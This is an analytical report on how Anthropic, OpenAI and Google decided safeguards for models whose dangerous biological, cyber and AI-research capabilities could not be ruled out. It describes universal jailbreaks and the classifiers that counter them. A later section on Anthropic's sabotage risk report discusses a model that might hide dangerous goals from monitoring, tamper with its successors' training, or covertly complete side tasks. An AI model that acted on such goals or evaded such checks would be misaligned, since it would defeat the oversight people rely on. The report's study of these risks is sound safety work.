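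Other results were reassuring. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 33 questions about biological weapons, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Every model could design DNA that would either assemble correctly or evade screening, but none could design DNA that did both. The experts found that Opus 4 still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

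### Why the results did not rule the threshold out

Anthropic had promised strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, so a few reassuring results could not offset a score of 83% on a realistic task. But one score above a rule-in level did not establish that a novice could succeed, because the volunteers' plans still had critical errors and nobody had tested hands-on work. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much hands-on skill mattered compared with knowledge. It also did not know how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and used a probabilistic model to estimate this.

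Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and largely agreed with Anthropic's decision. It thought the tests showed that language models could plausibly enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but were not strong evidence that the models do. It also thought the tests could not reveal much more. None of them covered physical skill, and they covered access to equipment only marginally at best.

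Anthropic gave little weight to the virology questions with images because it considered the test saturated, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the human experts. Epoch AI thought it was the most informative of the public tests because it covers practical knowledge that isn't on the internet. It also thought that beating experts on the test made uplift for amateurs more credible. On that view, beating the experts should also have counted against the models that Anthropic released under ASL-2.

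The Sonnet 4 decision is the more doubtful of the two. The model's scores of 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks fell between the rule-out and rule-in levels. Anthropic wrote only that the model was below the rule-in level, but a default-to-safe rule requires ruling the capability out. The uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. One critic doubted that anyone could rule out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4, or even for weaker models, given how little the tests could prove.

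In Anthropic's favour, Sonnet 4's uplift was close to the 1.53 that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the Deloitte experts found the two models similar. But this comparison supports Anthropic only if the earlier model was far below the threshold. Anthropic continued to release smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, under ASL-2 when it judged their weapons risk to be limited.

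### Ruling out the next level

For ASL-3, doubt was enough to make Anthropic act. To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, the company also had to show that the model was far enough below the thresholds after that one. Doubt at this second step would have counted against release. Anthropic had defined two such thresholds:

- **CBRN-4:** The model substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme. As a guide, it would enable people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team.
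- **AI R&D-4:** The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

Only the first threshold was expected to require ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic also labelled its tests for the second "ASL-4", but that threshold required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

The first of Anthropic's three kinds of evidence on CBRN-4 was a set of questions from SecureBio about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 45%, against 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that Opus 4's ability had not jumped. Counting only the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4 scored 81%, but Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic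 acknowledged that comparing each model with the previous one could miss a model crossing a threshold, and did not treat this test as strong evidence for ruling out CBRN-4 capability.

The second was a set of six computational tasks on analysing and engineering pathogens, developed with the company Faculty. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out level on four of them. Half of the outputs from the two Claude 4 models scored above it on the fifth task, and a substantial number did on the sixth. Anthropic thought that some of these high scores came from answers the models had found in the literature or already seen in training, and concluded that the models were still far from helping with new pathogens.

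Finally, one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned helpful-only versions of the models for two days. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This is weak support for a confident rule-out. Two of the three kinds of evidence relied on the earlier model being far below the threshold, and Anthropic described its own work on ASL-4 threats as preliminary. The conclusion still seems likely to be right, because CBRN-4 is a much higher threshold than CBRN-3, and a model whose plans contain critical errors even at the novice level probably can't turn junior biologists into a world-class weapons team.

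Anthropic had broader evidence on AI research. It first tested for an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard programming problems, short of the required half. When asked to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, it succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, above the 20% cut-off, and Anthropic stopped using that test to rule anything out.

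Anthropic then tested for AI R&D-4 itself. On one set of research tasks, it had committed in advance to a rule-out score of 0.6. Opus 4 scored 0.355, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.440. When a newer, generally stronger model does worse, the test may not have drawn out its full ability, and Anthropic suggested that it had mainly tuned the prompts and set-up for the older model. On other tasks, Opus 4 sped up one piece of machine-learning code more than 72-fold but stayed below the cutoff on the hardest version. None of the four Anthropic researchers who tried the model on their own work thought it could replace a junior colleague. The sample was tiny and the researchers worked for the company, but they knew the question well, and poor prompting alone can't easily explain why all four agreed.

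Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested Opus 4 before release, but Anthropic did not report what they found.

### What Anthropic switched on

The new classifiers meant to prevent misuse at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to stop people from getting help with a long process over many exchanges, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections on question after question.

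The main defence was a pair of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. These are language models that read what a user sends and what Claude writes, and block harmful content as it appears. To build them, Anthropic:

- wrote a list, called a constitution, of forbidden uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that might be legitimate but are close to the danger
- had a model generate example requests and answers for each category
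- trained the classifiers on the examples to block the harmful exchanges and let the others through

Slower monitoring systems search for jailbreaks that the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for them on public forums and black markets. When it learns of a new jailbreak, it generates many variations and retrains a classifier on them, aiming to close the gap within days or weeks. Early red-teaming found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it fixed. Anthropic also re-ran its biology-related test prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on and found that the safeguards blocked every harmful response. The prompts were simple, one-message requests, so the result is weak evidence of how the safeguards would fare against a patient attacker.

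The security standard required more than 100 new controls to protect the weights. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Company computers run only approved software. By May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related jobs, just inside the 5% to 10% range the policy had anticipated.

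The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Weights are very large files, so a lower limit makes them slower to steal and gives the security team more time to notice. If the weights took up one terabyte, copying them would take about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second and more than eleven days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and had not yet lowered them as far as it wanted.

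### The costs and the exit clause

Anthropic said that running the classifiers took a moderate amount of computing power. It also said that the released version wrongly blocked far fewer questions than the research version, and that it expected the remaining errors to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It gave no figures for either in its announcement, so outsiders could not weigh these drawbacks against the harm the safeguards might prevent. Organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

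The activation was provisional because Anthropic said it would continue to evaluate Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below CBRN-3.

Anthropic does not appear to have used the clause. To do so, it would have had to make the affirmative case it could not make in May, when several of its tests were already saturated. Newer models also made it less useful to settle the question for Opus 4. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, which it judged not to be "notably more capable" than Opus 4. The policy therefore required no new evaluations, though Anthropic ran some automated tests voluntarily. The doubt about Opus 4 carried over to Opus 4.1 without Anthropic having to resolve it.

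### The missing definition of ASL-4

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to define the warning-sign tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete reported that the current policy still did not publicly define ASL-4. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that, since October 2024, the levels had referred to sets of safeguards. Anthropic later added that it had defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

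Each side was partly right. The policy included the CBRN-4 threshold, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against it. But the policy did not describe the safeguards CBRN-4 would require, and Anthropic said only that it planned to describe them in a future update. The policy also did not contain the warning-sign tests. Anthropic had formally dropped its promise of those tests on 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the release, arguing that thresholds do not naturally come in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

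A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered whether the old promise would have applied, since Anthropic was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. Under that reading, a company could avoid every duty attached to a threshold by never deciding whether a model had crossed it, which would defeat the purpose of a default-to-safe rule.

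If Anthropic had been unable to rule out CBRN-4, it would have had no ASL-4 safeguards ready and would have faced pressure under its policy to hold the model back or improvise. It therefore had much more to lose from doubt about ASL-4 than from doubt about ASL-3, for which it had prepared.

### The security change of 14 May

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic counted any employee who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access, as a sophisticated insider.

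Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, it said the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to than a theft. The few employees able to steal the weights did not change that risk much. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic was worried about a model sabotaging the company's work from the inside, which does not require theft.

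Critics disagreed with both reasons. They argued that weights stolen for commercial purposes could spread to people who wanted weapons, and that if a model could do a researcher's job, a less scrupulous thief could use it to speed up dangerous AI development. They also pointed out that criminals often get into a company by hacking an employee's account, so a company can hardly be well protected against organised crime, as the standard still required, without being protected against misuse of an insider's access. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered, because the company had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. When another critic raised the risk of theft through the cloud companies that run the models, Anthropic pointed to the same amendment.

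The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had broken its own policy, which required ASL-3 security, or equally strong interim measures, as soon as the company could not rule out the threshold. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May and its security met only the new standard, it was in breach for a while. There are innocent explanations. Anthropic could have relied on temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or a late security review could have found a problem that the company then contained. Anthropic might also have decided about Opus 4 only after the amendment, but then it would have judged the model in the last eight days before release, under a standard it had just relaxed.

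The critic who set out these possibilities thought that a short lapse in security for Opus 4 would have done little harm, but was more concerned that outsiders could not tell which explanation was true. Anthropic had published the amendment and its reasons for it, but not the date it concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3.

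## July 2025 to February 2026: OpenAI and Google apply stronger safeguards on uncertain evidence

Anthropic's policy required the company to apply ASL-3 safeguards once it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. OpenAI and Google had no equally clear rule in the summer of 2025, but within about ten weeks of the Opus 4 release, each had applied stronger safeguards to a model without establishing that the model had reached a threshold.

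### How OpenAI decides whether a model is High

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help with a known threat. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. In both fields, a High model needs protection against theft and, before release, protection against misuse. (The Critical threshold first became an issue with OpenAI's Astra model in August 2026.)

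OpenAI judges a model in three steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold.
2. Staff put the results, with any doubts about the tests, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
3. The group weighs all the evidence. It can find that the model has reached the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

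If no automated test reaches its threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further. OpenAI doesn't have to make the kind of affirmative case that Anthropic required.

The framework has no rule for inconclusive deep dives. The closest provision is a promise to start work on safeguards, though not to apply them, when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. OpenAI also promises to account for the fact that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, but doesn't specify how much allowance to make. The group could therefore comply with the framework by either clearing a model with inconclusive results or treating it as High.

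OpenAI attaches no fixed consequence to doubt about a model's ability. Once it has classed a model as High, however, the group may recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If it isn't, it asks for more tests or better safeguards.

The group only advises the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives some people outside the leadership a chance to object.

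### If a rival releases a dangerous model

In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework sets four conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
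- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- Its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

These conditions put the burden of proof on OpenAI and set a higher standard than the one for finding a model below the High threshold. A company that wanted to avoid applying safeguards would probably find it easier to conclude that its model was below the threshold than to use this clause. The last condition also requires little if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any protection is better than none.

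Even if OpenAI never uses the clause, the group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions don't apply to this marginal-risk argument.

### ChatGPT agent: many small steps

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which searches the web, operates a browser and runs code for its user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said in a public statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), that he could not be sure the model had this ability, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

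On its own, the test evidence was mixed:

- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent beat earlier models but scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists, which was 42%.
- On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, although all of them, including the much older GPT-4o, had beaten the human average of 40%.
- On questions about practical knowledge that people rarely write down, it did better than the 63% that marked the top fifth of PhD experts, but did not beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

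SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the agent roughly as capable as OpenAI's o3 on tasks that did not require searching many sources, and better on tasks that did. In one test, SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depended on literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model with an independent 15% chance of answering each question correctly, matching o3's average, would get at least four right about 5% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

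SecureBio also had trouble with elicitation. In two other tests, the agent began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches, and it scored lower than o3. Anyone who looked only at those scores might have concluded that the agent was safer than the older model.

Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. These limits are a reason to doubt that the model had reached a threshold defined by help to novices. But the experts were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying,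 and nobody had measured how often such a person would succeed.

OpenAI was also cautious because its previous models had already been close to High, and it believed that several recent improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over the threshold. Anthropic had acknowledged the same problem when it ruled out CBRN-4 for Opus 4 partly by comparing the model with its predecessor. OpenAI's argument doesn't explain why it treated this model as High but not o3, though the agent's ability to combine many sources is a plausible reason.

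*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence and called its approach a model for other developers. The High classification requires security against theft as well as safeguards against misuse, and *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it met its High security standard. The post also considered the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

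### GPT-5: preparing for the next model

Three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in biology, but for a different reason. OpenAI wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of the threshold and that it was applying the safeguards primarily to prepare for future updates. Anthropic had similarly wanted ASL-3 working before it became mandatory.

The tests did not suggest that GPT-5 was more dangerous than o3, which OpenAI had released in April without treating it as High. These are SecureBio's results for the reasoning version of GPT-5:

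| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

SecureBio's experts also found GPT-5 and o3 broadly similar when they questioned versions that did not refuse requests. GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3 on OpenAI's new test of practical troubleshooting, which was built from protocols that were not online.

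OpenAI thus treated two models with roughly equal biological ability differently within four months, though its written rule had not changed. The main change was that OpenAI had built the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and could reuse them. Its framework encourages reuse by requiring a fresh assessment only if a new model might pose risks that an existing report on safeguards doesn't cover. In terms of the rule p × H × s > C, OpenAI had already incurred most of the cost C, so a lower probability of danger was enough to justify the safeguards.

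By February 2026 OpenAI was describing each new model as High in biology "like other recent models", so another inconclusive biology test would no longer change which safeguards a model got.

### gpt-oss: a release that nobody can recall

In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful ability to see the worst an attacker might do with it. The company concluded that even the fine-tuned version stayed below High.

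OpenAI's framework calls for testers to elicit as much capability as a realistic attacker could. This includes fine-tuning "if the weights will be released", since anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

Most safeguards don't work once a model's weights are public. OpenAI lists three ways to stop malicious users: make the model resist them, monitor what they do, or give access only to people it trusts. The last two are impossible because anyone can download the weights. OpenAI could still remove dangerous knowledge from the training data or from the model, but further training might put it back.

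A developer that can't determine whether a hosted model has reached the High threshold can therefore treat it as High and release it with classifiers. If the model is open, the cautious choice is usually not to publish the weights. The developer has to show more convincingly that an open model is below the threshold, because it can't rely on classifiers once the weights are public.

The developer of an open model also has to rule the threshold out for longer. Suppose a company would discover within three months that a hosted model was dangerous and could then block the misuse, whereas an open model might stay in use for three years. If attacks are equally likely in every month, wrongly clearing the open model does twelve times as much expected harm. A company that would accept a 5% chance of being wrong about the hosted model should therefore accept only about 0.4% for the open one. The difference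 would be smaller if better open models soon replaced this one, since its marginal risk would then shrink, and larger if the hosted model had safeguards from the start.

Later improvements in elicitation are also a problem, because OpenAI reassesses its tests as methods improve but cannot recall an open model after release. Fine-tuning by the developer gives the best available evidence of what attackers could do, much better than testing the model as released, but it shows only what one team managed with the methods of 2025.

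OpenAI also had more to gain from a clear "below High" finding for gpt-oss than for GPT-5. Treating GPT-5 as High meant extending existing safeguards, while treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant cancelling the release. This incentive is not evidence that the finding was wrong, and a weaker model may well be easier to show to be below High, but it is a good reason for outsiders to check such a finding before a developer releases the weights.

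### GPT-5.3-Codex: the first High model in cybersecurity

OpenAI judged two of its earlier coding models to be below the High threshold in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* described the model as very capable but below the threshold, and said OpenAI expected models to cross it soon. OpenAI repeated the finding and the forecast for GPT-5.2-Codex.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It again wrote that it had no definitive evidence, but this time added that it was taking precautions because it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model reached the threshold. In the two biology cases, it had pointed to small steps adding up and to being ready for later models. Its reason for GPT-5.3-Codex was much closer to Anthropic's default-to-safe rule, although OpenAI's framework still had no such rule.

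Chief executive Sam Altman was more definite. According to Fortune (2026), he posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Failing to rule out that a model has reached a threshold is different from finding that it has, and "no definitive evidence" is compatible with a probability of 5% or of 90%. Altman's post suggests that OpenAI's estimate may have been fairly high, or he may have just shortened the message. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by publishing a probability, as Collman and colleagues had urged companies to do.

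It isn't clear what evidence would have been enough to rule out High capability. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was below the High threshold while predicting that models would cross it in the near future, so the margin was probably small. If OpenAI had strictly applied the "cannot rule out" standard, it might have had to treat that model as High too.

The company said it was using its most comprehensive cybersecurity safeguards so far, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, and "trusted access" to advanced abilities. Trusted access matters more in cybersecurity than in most fields because defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers, so a filter that blocked everyone would also stop companies from finding and fixing flaws in their own software.

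### What an alert obliges Google to do

Google built its framework around early warnings. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) defined Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the minimum abilities a model needs to play a part in causing severe harm. It promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to be warned before a model reached a CCL.

Google has revised the framework three times. Version 2.0 (February 2025) covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) added harmful manipulation and summarised the conditions under which Google accepts a risk. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

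The warnings depend on alert thresholds, which Google sets slightly below a CCL. An alert means that a model may reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment. For example, if test scores tend to rise by ten points between assessments and 80 points corresponds to the CCL, the alert should come at 70 or lower. The gap is a safety margin like Anthropic's original sixfold buffer, though Google doesn't publish its size.

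When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL, analyse the risk, and draw up a response plan. Most plans focus on stronger safeguards, but Google does not have to treat the model as if it had reached the CCL. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. In version 3.0, Google had suggested adding further assessments in such a case. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could also rewrite a test that had triggered too early, but only with its board's approval.

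Google accepts the risk of a model if its assessment indicates that the model has not reached any threshold. If the model has reached a misuse threshold, Google must find that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and for a CCL it must support that finding with a safety case. Google's framework has no general rule for a model that has set off an alert and may have reached the CCL.

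The exception is the "cannot rule out" threshold for models that might undermine human control. This threshold was only illustrative in version 3.0, but since version 3.1 Google has had to periodically assess the remaining risk once a model reaches it.

Google also gives more weight than OpenAI to other companies' models. If a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already public, Google may count the marginal risk of its own release as low. Its framework doesn't require it to announce this or to stay more protective than the other developer. Google may also accept weaker security if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't say who makes these judgements beyond an "appropriate governance function". A review in the Substack newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the lower thresholds but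 found the new governance section thin and the framework too reliant on internal judgement.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google applied the alert system to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on 1 August 2025, when version 2.0 was in force. Google ran its full set of tests because the model differed so much from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro.

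A model would reach the relevant biological critical capability level (CCL) if it significantly helped an actor with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Deep Think beat Google's previous models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry benchmark that the company reported. Experts who graded its longer answers often found them more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Google considered multiple-choice questions a test of knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, so the high scores could not show that the model had reached the CCL.

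Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold. In the column for whether the model had reached the CCL, Google wrote that more evaluation was needed and that "proactive mitigations" were in place. It released the model with measures to block dangerous answers, monitor for misuse, and act against abusive accounts. An internal safety case supported these measures, but outsiders could not assess it, and Google withheld details of the threats it had considered to avoid helping attackers.

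To take this precaution, Google only had to add safeguards against misuse, because its models already met the security level that its framework then recommended for this CCL. Acting on an alert would have been stronger evidence of the company's caution if the CCL had required months of security work. Google has since raised the recommended level somewhat, to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

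Deep Think was also above the alert threshold for cybersecurity, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached, but Google ruled that Deep Think had not reached the cyber CCL. On one set of practice attacks, it solved 73 of 76 easy challenges and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of 13 hard ones. Google still kept safeguards in place and tested more often. Both alerts therefore led to extra safeguards, although the other one left open whether the model had reached the relevant CCL.

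Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, reports that the model had more cyber ability than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold, but remained below the CCL. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, reproduces the passage. Google thus concluded that its model was below the CCL in the same month that OpenAI decided it could not clear GPT-5.3-Codex. The models and thresholds differ, so this does not show that Google was less careful. Several Gemini models in a row had now reached the alert threshold, which is meant to warn of an approaching CCL, and each time Google had to decide how close the CCL was.

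### Three frameworks compared

The table compares the version of Anthropic's policy that applied to Opus 4 with version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.1 of Google's. Anthropic has since replaced that version of its policy.

| | Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Google 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |
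| What keeps a model on ordinary safeguards | A strong case that it is far enough below the threshold | The group's judgement, which may rest on automated tests alone | An assessment that indicates it has not reached the threshold |
| Unclear evidence | Treat the model as over the threshold | More research, then no rule | A response plan after an alert, then no general rule |
| Weaker safeguards at a rival | May lower its own if it admits the overall risk and presses for regulation | May lower its own under four conditions | May count the marginal risk as low |

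Amazon's rule differs more from Anthropic's than OpenAI's or Google's does. Read literally, it would have allowed the release of ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Deep Think with ordinary safeguards, because the evidence did not demonstrate that any of them had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI and Google applied stronger safeguards when the evidence was uncertain, but neither had committed to a rule requiring this. California's SB 53 enforces such a rule only if the company has written it down. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had judged, on the same evidence, that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High, OpenAI could have released it without the extra safeguards and still have followed its framework.

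## November 2025 to September 2026: Anthropic finds thresholds hard to rule out and rewrites its policy

Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic already had a default-to-safe rule. By November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, it was struggling to apply that rule to automated AI research. Three months later it replaced the whole policy and dropped the rule.

The old policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do a junior researcher's job. This threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had. A model reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. AI R&D-5 required much stronger security. Anthropic had never described this security in detail, but its staff generally took it to mean protecting model weights from state-backed hackers.

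### After the checkpoint

With weaker models, Anthropic could rule out both thresholds with one set of tests, the two-to-eight-hour software tasks that served as a checkpoint below AI R&D-4. A model that can't reliably finish such tasks can't replace a junior researcher, whose projects last for weeks, and is therefore also unlikely to speed up the whole field dramatically. Failing the tests ruled out the thresholds only if the testers had elicited the model's full ability.

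Passing the checkpoint proved much less, because test tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, whereas a researcher has to decide what to try and notice when a result is wrong. A model could pass and still be far from AI R&D-4.

Anthropic could not easily rule out that Opus 4.5 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed its capability thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), complained that the models were now passing the tests and that the remaining assessments rested on "vibes". Anthropic made a similar point in its log of policy updates on 10 February 2026. It wrote that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

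One subjective method is to ask researchers whether the model could do a junior colleague's job, as Anthropic had done with four researchers for Opus 4. If four randomly chosen researchers all say no, the 95% upper bound on the share of their colleagues who would say yes is still 53%. Getting that bound below 10% would take 29 researchers all saying no. A larger survey would still have other problems, because the respondents work for the company and may know what a yes would trigger.

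The finding on Opus 4.6 still seems likely to be right, because a model that *fully* automates a job cannot have serious gaps in its skills. Mowshowitz also thought that the models could not do this yet, but he complained that Anthropic had promised to rule it out with tests and was now relying on impressions.

### The Sabotage Risk Report

In addition to its finding, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The concern is that a model with wide access inside an organisation might, for example, tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe.

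The affirmative case required at AI R&D-4 would have covered much the same risk as the report, so Anthropic did roughly what the threshold required without conceding that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. This resembles the precautionary activation of ASL-3 in May 2025, except that Anthropic had then said it could not rule out that its model had crossed the relevant threshold. This time it said Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, and added the report because it did not want to rely only on that judgement.

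Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6 also appears in its first general Risk Report, published later that month, which Mowshowitz reviewed. It has four main claims:

- Models trained in Anthropic's usual way are relatively unlikely to develop dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
- Simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring and outside testing found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
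- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these checks. When testers told it to carry out a side task without being discovered, it had only limited success.
- Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason out of sight or to act on its own over long periods.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Mowshowitz agreed about Opus 4.6 but pointed out that the argument depends mostly on the last two claims, because a model that could hide its goals would pass the checks in the second claim whether or not it was dangerous. The argument therefore relies largely on what the model is unable to do, so it weakens as models improve. He also thought Anthropic had defined the danger too narrowly by looking for a model with a consistent hostile plan, since a model could do serious damage by taking convenient shortcuts without any such plan.

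### Why Anthropic wanted a new policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained the change in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It had hoped capability thresholds would create agreement about risk. When a model reached one, Anthropic would adopt the safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them.

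Anthropic's main example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, but neither those results nor the laboratory trial with novices settled the question. Anthropic had taken precautions when the evidence was ambiguous, but its uncertainty gave it only a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended it under his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the companies' warnings to persuade governments. He expected a long period in which a company could show neither that its models were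 safe nor that they were dangerous.

A company can live with this ambiguity if the safeguards are manageable, as they were for ASL-3. Anthropic did not expect them to be at higher levels. The research organisation RAND considers SL5, its security standard for stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, currently impossible to achieve. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of models crossing CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years. He saw no plausible way to make the company secure against states in that time, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

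He argued that this prospect was already distorting Anthropic's judgement. He thought that declaring a model had crossed either threshold could have severely damaged the company and would have brought the public little benefit. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. But he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

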